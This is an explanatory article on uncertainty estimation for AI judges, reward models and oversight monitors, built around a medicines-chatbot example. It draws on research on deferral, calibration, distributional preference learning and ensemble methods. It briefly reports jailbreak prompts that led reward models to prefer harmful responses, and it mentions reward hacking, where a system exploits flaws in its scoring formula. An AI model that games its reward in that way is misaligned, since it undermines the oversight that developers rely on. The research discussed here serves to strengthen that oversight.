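# Uncertainty Estimation in Active Learning and Robust Training of Language Models

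## What it means for a model to know where it is uncertain

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means measuring how likely a model's prediction is to be wrong. Active learning lets an algorithm choose which examples people label, usually using such a measure, so that a model learns more from fewer labels. Robust training aims to produce models that keep behaving well on rare or unfamiliar inputs. The three are connected for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because reliable judgments of their outputs are expensive and developers have to decide where to use them.

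Researchers often say loosely that a model "knows what it doesn't know". They mean that its uncertainty measure is high on the inputs where the model is likely to be wrong and low on the rest, and they imply nothing about awareness.

### A developer with too few experts

Suppose a developer's language model answers 100,000 questions about medicines a day, and the developer can pay pharmacists to check 500 of the answers. This model is the *policy*, the AI system that the developer trains and oversees. (The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule that chooses an agent's next action based on what it has observed and done so far.) For the other 99,500 answers, the developer has to rely on a *judge*, a cheaper AI model that scores the policy's outputs in place of the pharmacists, in training or in use.

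A judge that outputs a number is a *reward model*. Developers usually train one on preference comparisons, labels that record which of two responses a person prefers, and then train the policy to get high scores from it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave a practical reason for this arrangement in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reinforcement learning algorithm can need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, and no person can give feedback on every move. Many developers now prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge instead. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) cites evidence that these judges' scores often don't match human evaluations.

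The mismatch is likely to be worst where the judge has the least training data. Suppose its training labels cover questions users asked last spring, and then a new drug comes on the market or users start pasting in their blood test results. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later. The judge still scores the answers to these new inputs, but nothing in a score shows that the judge has no basis for it.

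The 500 daily checks catch individual bad answers and supply labels that improve the judge. If the developer picks the 500 at random, most of them will go to routine answers that the judge already scores correctly. An active learning algorithm could do better if it has some signal of where the judge is likely to be wrong because it has too few labels.

### Google DeepMind's claim, read weakly and strongly

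*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is a Google DeepMind research agenda on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The paper, published in April 2025, starts from the premise that human oversight is expensive and will stay so. Even if AI systems help people to evaluate outputs, checking every action will cost too much in training, and more so in deployment. A limited amount of expensive oversight will probably keep a system from doing harm in the average case, but it can still miss rare failures, particularly under distribution shift, so developers delegate oversight to cheap judges.

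Judges that are cheaper to run are less accurate than the oversight they replace and typically weaker than the policy they oversee. Shah and colleagues do not expect better training to remove this problem, because any useful learning system must have some bias in how it generalizes from its examples, and that bias is unlikely to match exactly the one its designers wanted. A judge will therefore be wrong on some unfamiliar inputs. It can pass those cases to a more reliable and more expensive judge, a step known as *deferral*, but to do so it needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) set the same requirement in a shorter companion piece, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, where they write that a monitor that is unsure whether an action is safe should reject the action or flag it for review.

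The agenda uses uncertainty in both monitoring and robust training. In monitoring, a filter that takes little compute flags nearly all bad cases along with many harmless ones, then passes the suspicious or unclear cases to progressively more precise judges. Uncertainty helps decide when to pass a case on. In robust training, the judge scores new inputs or defers on them, and helps find the inputs most worth training on. Shah and colleagues conclude that both "benefit significantly from, and may even require, models that maintain uncertainty".

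That sentence contains a weak claim, that uncertainty estimates help, and a strong one, that robust training and monitoring do not work without them. The weak claim can be tested directly by giving two teams the same label budget, having one choose inputs by uncertainty and the other at random, and comparing the resulting models. A single method that succeeded without uncertainty estimates would refute the strong claim.

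The agenda supports the weak reading much better. It lists several approaches to robust training that need no uncertainty estimate, such as altering existing training data to make new examples, prompting language models to write inputs on which other models do badly, and searching directly for inputs that break the policy. Shah and colleagues also concede that standard active learning algorithms often fail to find inputs of that last kind. The best support for the strong reading is their point about generalization. If every judge is wrong on some inputs, and nobody can list those inputs in advance, something has to flag them. But a separate detector that measures how unusual an input is might do this, and the agenda mentions such detectors too.

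Shah and colleagues also allow "maintain uncertainty" to mean either traditional Bayesian probabilities or reasoning in ordinary language. If a judge that writes "unclear, ask a pharmacist" already counts, then nearly any system that defers will satisfy the strong reading, and the claim loses most of its content. The claim is more substantive when "uncertainty" means a quantity that someone can compute and check.

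### Calibration, and two sources of doubt

The first property to check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated judge gives each of a set of answers an 80% chance of being acceptable, the pharmacists accept 80% of them. Shah and colleagues want judges to have calibrated uncertainty about the verdict of the most reliable oversight available, which in this case is the pharmacists'. They note that calibration follows automatically if a model trains on the same distribution it will face, with a loss function that rewards honest probabilities. Judges made from general-purpose language models do not meet that condition. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that language models tend to be overconfident. In one of their examples, a model gives a wrong figure for the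 lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked, responds that it is "100% confident".

Good calibration would still not be enough for the developer to choose which 500 answers to send. If the pharmacists accept 90% of all answers, a judge that outputs 90% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not rank the answers. A judge whose scores vary can still give two answers the same 50% for different reasons.

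Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness, or from disagreement in the labels themselves, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. It is *epistemic* when it comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

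Both kinds of uncertainty occur in language models. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an aleatoric example and the seventh decimal place of the square root of two, which GPT-4o mini got wrong, as an epistemic one. For the medicines developer, an aleatoric case would be a blunt but accurate answer that half the pharmacists find acceptable and half do not. An epistemic case would be an answer about a drug that none of the training labels mention.

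Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of the judge's uncertainty may not matter if the judge must decide immediately. The source matters when someone can postpone the decision or pay for more information, and the developer can do both.

### Splitting the total into two parts

The standard way to separate the two kinds needs several versions of the judge, all consistent with the labels so far. The developer might get them by training the judge more than once from different random starting points. Each version outputs a probability *p* that an answer is acceptable. The uncertainty in that output is its entropy, in bits:

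H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, take the entropy of the average prediction as the total uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is what remains:

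epistemic part = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions)

Suppose two versions of the judge score two answers, A and B. Both give A, the blunt answer, 0.5. Answer B follows the printed leaflet but leaves out the usual advice to see a doctor. The first version has learned the rule "approve whatever follows the leaflet", and the second has learned "approve whatever sends the patient to a doctor". The two rules agreed on every training example but disagree on B, so the first version gives it 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01.

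| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The two answers look equally uncertain if we consider only the average or the total. Suppose a pharmacist approves answer B. If the developer gave the two versions equal weight beforehand, Bayes' rule moves the weight on version 1 from 0.5 to 0.99. Uncertainty about which version is right falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, and this reduction of 0.92 bits equals the epistemic part. A rejection would reduce it by the same amount, but in favour of version 2. On answer A, both versions gave approval the same probability, so the pharmacist's verdict would leave the weights unchanged, and only B is worth labelling. Depeweg and colleagues show that the epistemic part always equals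 the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters from seeing the label. This is why it can serve as a selection rule, a formula for ranking unlabelled examples.

The calculation depends on the versions making different predictions where the judge is ignorant. If two versions had both learned nothing about a new drug, each might predict 0.5, and the formula would then count their ignorance as irreducible disagreement.

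In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked an LLM judge to predict dice rolls from verbal descriptions. The judge gave every face equal odds whenever the description was uninformative. Lail therefore uses a small statistical model instead of comparing versions of the judge. The model estimates how far to trust each of the judge's predictions, converts that trust into an equivalent number of labels, and adds the number of real labels available.

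Lail then tested the method on a task close to the developer's problem. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge predicted how the 100 labels would divide, and each rule for collecting more labels could pick a tenth of the pairs. Ranking by the epistemic part removed 15.0 units of error in the estimated label proportions, against 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. A cruder rule, which picked the pairs with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 to show which of the two rules is better. Lail attributes this to the data, because the pairs were all about equally unfamiliar to the judge and differed in almost nothing but the number of labels they already had. The result is good evidence against using total uncertainty to choose which pairs to label,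 but it gives a developer who can simply count labels no reason yet to estimate anything more elaborate.

### How cleanly the two kinds separate

Researchers dispute both the definitions and the estimates. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider an extreme form of answer B in which only two candidate models remain, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the entropy formula. Other theorists, who measure it by how many models are still plausible, put it close to zero because the data have eliminated all but two.

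In practice the two estimates are often correlated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so ranking the images by either one gave a similar order. Lail separated the two more cleanly on the dice. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die, but the statistical model in that experiment had the quality of each description as an input.

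In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off when there is little data. They still find it useful for choosing which example to label next, because it tracks what a model learns in the short run better than what it could learn eventually.

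In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives a proof that applies directly to distribution shift. Young constructs a case in which the formula counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, but more training data cannot reduce it because the data come from a region that carries no information about the question. In the developer's case, every label so far might concern adult patients, while the pharmacists' verdict on a dosing answer for a child depends on a rule that never affects adults. One label on a child's case would then remove the uncertainty, which no number of additional adult labels could reduce.

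## Deciding what the model should be uncertain about: acceptable behavior or correct facts

In the medicines case, "80%" might be the chance that a dose is correct, or the chance that a pharmacist would accept the answer containing it. The developer has to choose one before estimating anything, because the two require different labels and tests. Four questions that users might ask show how the two probabilities can differ.

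| | Acceptability is clear | Acceptability is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the facts | An adult with a headache asks for the usual dose of paracetamol. | A user asks how much paracetamol damages the liver and gives no reason. |
| The model lacks the facts | A user asks whether a drug approved last week interacts with warfarin. | A user asks how to stop taking that new drug without telling their doctor. |

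The model can answer the liver question exactly, but it is uncertain whether it should, since the user may be a worried parent or may be planning an overdose. The model cannot answer the warfarin question, but any pharmacist would accept the reply "I don't know, so check before you combine them". A developer who flagged only factual doubt would send the warfarin reply for review unnecessarily and let the liver reply through.

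Acceptability is broader than correctness, because a pharmacist will reject an answer for being false as well as for other reasons. Oversight depends on judging acceptability, which is much harder to measure than correctness.

### A target that nobody can look up

A reference book settles the usual dose of paracetamol, but no book settles the liver question. The nearest thing to a correct answer is an overseer's considered judgment, and developers seldom have that either. The aim of Google DeepMind's agenda is an oversight signal as good as a person would give who understood all of the AI system's reasons and could reflect without limit. What a developer can actually collect is the verdict of a pharmacist with a few minutes to spare. Another pharmacist may disagree with it, and the developer may change the rules next month, which can leave a judge miscalibrated although no fact about any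 drug has changed. (Factual questions can be ambiguous too, like "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, but there the user can say which championship they meant.)

The agenda proposes calibrating the judge to the most reliable oversight available. This makes the problem manageable because the judge's probability becomes a forecast of the overseer's verdict, which the developer can check by asking for that verdict. But a perfectly calibrated judge will reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it. They also expect more powerful systems to raise ambiguous questions "where we ourselves have high uncertainty". They list this as an open challenge and do not define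 what calibration would mean there.

Suppose that 60% of all pharmacists would accept a certain answer. The chance that a randomly chosen pharmacist accepts it is 60%, but the chance that a majority accepts it is about 65% for a panel of three and about 98% for a panel of 101. A judge could output any of these numbers and be calibrated to a different definition of "the pharmacists' verdict". A developer who doesn't specify the definition cannot tell a well-calibrated judge from an overconfident one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which develops a statistical correction for judges' errors, avoids this problem by assuming that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol has resolved it. According to its discussion of limitations, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments when disagreement remains.

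### What a further label would settle

A judge's doubt about acceptability can come from at least four places, and a further label does something different in each.

| Source of doubt | Example | Would another label reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A vague rule | "Do not replace a doctor's advice" leaves open whether stating a maximum dose counts. | Only if it comes from someone who can decide what the rule means |
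| Disagreement among people | Half the pharmacists accept a blunt answer and half do not. | No, it only makes the estimate of the split more exact |
| A judge too weak to tell | Every pharmacist spots a dangerous interaction that the judge misses. | Yes if the judge lacked examples, but hardly if it cannot follow the pharmacology |
| A situation no rule anticipated | An AI agent, acting for a patient, asks for a repeat prescription. | Yes, once someone with authority has decided the case |

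*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) shows that vague rules can leave much doubt about whether a response is acceptable. The researchers gave three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text of OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how its models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.42. In one case, a model had described a simplified procedure for assessing loans. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the response as educational, while o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text rather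 than to oversights.

Their scenarios forced a choice between two values, so the judges would presumably disagree less about ordinary requests. Still, more verdicts from the same three judges would mostly reproduce the split over the loan answer, while adding one sentence to the specification about when a disclaimer is necessary could end it. Some of the other conflicts they found are between the principles themselves. The specification tells models to assume users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, and it may be impossible to do both for a request like the liver question.

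*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreements between annotators into those caused by mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Mistakes call for better training of annotators, ambiguity for a clearer policy, and differences in values for a discussion of whose view should count. To tell these causes apart, the researchers fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels. The model shows which of 483 concepts, such as a mention of ammunition, lead that annotator to call a text unsafe. These models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers warn that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule means choosing between values.

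*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a case where annotators seem to disagree because of their values, or at least their thresholds. The study compared classifiers that separate hate speech from merely offensive posts, trained on the majority's label, on the full spread of labels, or with a separate output for each annotator. Moving away from the majority label improved only calibration and did not recover accuracy on posts near the boundary. Among pairs of annotators who had chosen different labels for such a post, 73% had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs had noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds, and collecting more labels will not change that.

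Human labels can help when an AI judge lacks information about what people expect. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), AI judges decided whether an agent's message leaked private information or left out something the task needed. When the judges were first shown people's labels for the same prompt, they agreed more with one another and with the researchers' own careful labels. The comparison covered only 60 responses. It is evidence that labels help with prompts people have already labeled, but much weaker evidence that they would help with new prompts.

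### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A standard reward model has no way to represent disagreement. It gives each response a single score *r*, and developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the chance that someone prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answers A and B get equal scores whether all the pharmacists find them equally good or half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

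Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. They prove that standard training combines preferences from different hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score, even though it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Each comparison records only which response won, not how strongly the person preferred it.

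Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats its score as a draw from that normal distribution. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Training adjusts both outputs until the formula fits the recorded choices. A response that wins and loses unpredictably ends up with a large σ.

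The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They removed the record of which instruction applied, and the method still detected the conflict. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the text itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 0.53 for one trained on both.

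They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful output. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A second distributional version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers ranked responses by average score. When they ranked by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at picking the more helpful response was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Predicting the spread of scores therefore reduced harmful choices only when the researchers used it to rank responses cautiously.

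Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread of their reward model's distributions does not model uncertainty from limited data and need not narrow even with infinite data. A developer who ranked answers by σ would send the pharmacists the most divisive ones and might miss an answer about a new drug. The spread in their experiment could narrow if the data recorded which instruction each annotator had followed. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) raises the further objection that the method averages over annotators separately for each response, and so loses the fact that the same person made many of the choices. If a third of pharmacists reject each of two answers, the model cannot show whether the same third rejected both.

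Annotators disagree often enough in preference data to justify this effort. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of responses, with three to five annotators for each pair. Excluding ties and slight preferences, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Length was the most frequent cause, and vague requests and formatting were also common. Plain errors in a response contributed to 14% of the analysed disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

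They then tested whether reward models can tell divided pairs from agreed ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where 0.5 is guessing. Standard reward models, judged by treating a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of division, got between 0.40 and 0.49. The normal-distribution version of distributional preference learning reached 0.55 and 0.57 but was clearly worse than the others at predicting which response people preferred. The researchers' own variants, which also learn from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, reached 0.58 to 0.65 without predicting preferences less well. This is better than chance but too weak for a developer to rely on alone. A language model prompted to act as judge did not distinguish the two kinds of pair. In the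 first dataset, it named a winner in 74% of the divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

Another option is to train a judge to predict the proportions directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, rewarded judges with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the judge's stated probability that people prefer response B, and *y* is 1 if one sampled annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of annotators prefer B, the average reward is highest when *p* is 0.7, so the judge can learn the proportion even though it is trained only on single votes. For a judge built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the mean squared error in the predicted proportions was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best prompting method.

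The gain in calibration was less impressive. Temperature scaling, which fits one number to soften all of a model's probabilities, calibrated Gemma slightly better than the new training did, although it did worse on a second model. The researchers also generated the votes by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as randomly chosen personas, instead of asking people, and it is doubtful how well such votes match real disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites 2026 work by Ni and colleagues, which found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted from the text, with moderate success, how much people's ratings of offensive language would vary. Their models did worst on the items where opinions were most opposed, and often underestimated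 how opposed they were.

### Calibration of safety classifiers and judges

Safety classifiers decide whether to flag a message or response as harmful, so they judge a kind of acceptability. In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reported that nine of them tended to be overconfident across 12 benchmarks, and that their calibration was notably poor under jailbreak attacks. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared such classifiers with six general-purpose open models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, which ranged from toxic chat to everyday moral judgments. All six general models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from about 0.13 to 0.37, where 0 is perfect. This metric groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The specialised classifiers were better calibrated, but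 several missed more of the harmful content they were not designed to detect.

Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful content, more than any other. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among specialised classifiers, where two of the most accurate had less reliable confidence. Temperature scaling cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a developer who sends the 500 least confident verdicts to pharmacists would send the same 500 with or without it. The ranking was still informative, since sending the least confident cases to people reduced the error rate on the rest for every model.

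A judge's stated confidence can be much less useful than that. In Lail's dice experiment, the judge also rated its confidence in each prediction from 0 to 100. The judge's average rating was 91 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when it had a description good enough for an almost exact prediction. Sending the cases with the lowest ratings to experts did no better than choosing cases at random.

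Few studies have checked whether an uncertainty method that works on trivia questions also works on questions of acceptable behavior. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, identifies correctness as the default test in the literature. The other tests in its classification are whether a response is grounded in the supplied context, whether the question is underspecified, and whether a model's own uncertainty signals agree with one another. The classification does not include a test of whether an overseer would accept the behavior.

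Hu's results are some of the best evidence that methods carry over. Token probabilities and temperature scaling come from ordinary classification, and both were useful for flagging harm. But the benchmarks give each item a single correct label, and most items seem to be clear cases. Two AI judges that relabelled 150 of them under the original policies agreed closely with the existing labels, and for one benchmark Hu left out every item that people had scored in the middle of the toxicity scale. The evidence on contested cases points the other way, since the reward models could not recognise divided pairs. A developer can reasonably expect a factual method to transfer only where reviewers would agree.

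### Inverse reward design

An older proposal makes the objective itself the thing to be uncertain about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior, with particular situations in mind. The system should therefore treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. By Bayes' rule:

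P(true objective | written formula) ∝ P(written formula | true objective, training situations) × P(true objective)

The first factor on the right is large when following the written formula in the training situations would have served that objective well.

Suppose the medicines developer writes the rule "reward complete dosing information" while looking only at questions from adults. The true objective might be complete information for everybody, or complete information for adults and a referral to a doctor for children. Either objective would have led the developer to write the same rule, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, they still are. On an adult's question, a full answer scores +1 under both objectives, so the variance is 0. On a child's question, it scores +1 under one and −1 under the other, so the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The system avoids actions with high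 variance or asks the developer. Unlike the spread in distributional preference learning, this uncertainty is about what one developer wants, so the developer's answer would remove it.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the formula. The main objection is that the calculation can only assign probability to objectives that somebody has included. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the system also asks the designer questions, says the method needs a designer whose formula approximately serves the true objective, a known set of formulas to choose from, and a range of possible true objectives over which Bayesian inference is feasible. The last requirement is hard to meet for a language model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes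 that the true reward function is "too complex to codify exactly". If neither candidate in the medicines example allows for a user who is planning an overdose, both will score a complete answer to the liver question at +1, so the variance will be 0 and the system will answer without asking anyone.

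## Estimating uncertainty with several versions of a model

The entropy formula compares versions of a judge that all fit the labels so far. A judge with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, may have only a few thousand labels to fit, so a vast number of versions with different parameter values fit them about equally well. Training makes these versions agree on the labelled answers but not necessarily about a new drug, so their disagreement there can reveal epistemic uncertainty.

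In Bayesian terms, each setting θ has a probability given the training data D, known as its posterior probability. The ideal prediction *y* for an input *x* averages over all the settings:

P(y | x, D) = average of P(y | x, θ), with θ drawn from P(θ | D)

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so practical methods replace the full posterior with a limited number of settings or a simple distribution. The methods that use less compute mostly do so by sharing more of the model between versions, which also limits how far the versions can disagree.

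### Deep ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. The developer averages the members' predicted probabilities and can measure their disagreement with the entropy formula or the variance of their scores. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, cites evidence that deep ensembles outperform more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks, including detecting unfamiliar inputs. But an ensemble of ten needs ten times as much storage as a single network, and ten times as much computation to train and run. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) notes that these requirements limit the use of full ensembles in ordinary fine-tuning of language models.

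Dropout needs only one trained network. At each training step, the developer sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero so the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same input ten times, they get ten slightly different predictions, as if they had run ten thinner networks. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a variant that adds dropout only when the model makes predictions, so it works on a model that has already been trained.

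Dropout requires ten runs per input and no extra storage, but it may change calibration very little. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods for fine-tuned language models, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 160 commonsense questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.241 without dropout at test time and 0.238 with it.

### Laplace approximation

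The Laplace approximation starts from one trained model and measures how fast the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The data determine a parameter precisely if a small change to it makes the fit much worse, and leave it uncertain if many other values would fit about as well.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply this to a reward model. Near the trained parameters θ*, the loss is approximately

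L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. There is no first-order term because θ* is a minimum. The loss equals minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, so the posterior is approximately a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. With a single parameter, a curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and a curvature of 100 gives 0.1.

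The difficulty is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a nine-billion-parameter judge, that is about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Cercola and colleagues compute H only for the final layer of their reward model, which has about 512 parameters, so the matrix has about 262,000 entries. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that the rest of the network passes to a linear final layer, the variance of the score is

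Var(score) = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

The variance is large when φ(x) points in a direction that was rare among the training answers. To compare two responses, the developer replaces φ(x) with the difference between their φ values.

This version takes little compute and needs no change to training, but it ignores uncertainty about the layers before the final one. If the network represents a new drug almost exactly as it represents an old one, the variance will stay low. A normal distribution around one solution can also miss other solutions that fit the labels just as well. For example, the two rules that disagree about answer B, "follow the leaflet" and "send the patient to a doctor", might be far apart in parameter space.

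### Ensembled and Bayesian adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction, the adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

B has only *r* columns and A has only *r* rows, where *r*, the rank, is often 8. With a rank of 8, the adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

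An adapter ensemble repeats this small piece of training. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) used five rank-8 adapters trained from different random seeds. When the model writes text instead of giving a score, the developer must combine the disagreement across many words. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies the entropy formula at every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results over the 7% of tokens with the most disagreement.

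A Bayesian adapter learns a probability distribution over adapters instead of several separate adapters. In Bayesian LoRA by Backprop (BLoB), every number in the matrix A has a mean and a variance. Each training step draws a random A from these distributions, and the loss penalizes them for moving far from a standard normal distribution. After training, the developer draws perhaps ten adapters and averages their predictions.

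Other designs reduce the number of random quantities. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) inserts a list of *r* random numbers between B and A. This method, ScalaBL, adds only about 1,000 parameters to the whole model. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches some of the adapter's *r* components on and off. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) takes a finished adapter and adds as much random noise as it can without raising the loss on a reference dataset by more than a set tolerance.

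All of these take little compute to train, and most runs in the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* experiments took 5 to 20 minutes. Using them takes more compute with each added draw, because every draw needs its own pass through the entire language model.

### One backbone and two hundred small heads

An epistemic neural network avoids those repeated passes. It takes an index *z* alongside its usual input and gives a different prediction for each value of *z*. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a reward model of this kind on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The shared part of the network, the backbone, runs once and turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them. Small networks called heads then turn the embedding into scores.

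One head gives the ordinary score. Another 100 "prior" heads have random parameters that never change, and 100 more heads learn from the preference comparisons. Member *z* of the ensemble adds the outputs of one head of each kind:

score_z = prior head_z + trained head_z

The additional heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. The backbone trains only with the ordinary head and stays fixed while the other 100 trainable heads train.

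To see why each member has a prior head, suppose the labels imply that one answer should score 2 points more than another. If the first prior head puts the gap at +1 and the second at −1, the first trained head learns a gap of +1 and the second a gap of +3, so both members predict +2. For two answers about a new drug, the prior heads might give arbitrary gaps of +1.5 and −1.5, but the trained heads have no labels from which to learn to cancel them, so the members stay about 3 points apart. Without the prior heads, 100 heads trained on the same embeddings and labels could easily extrapolate in the same way, and their agreement about the new drug would not be evidence that they were right.

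*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier design, which kept the members of an ensemble different from one another by penalizing changes to their parameters from their random starting values.

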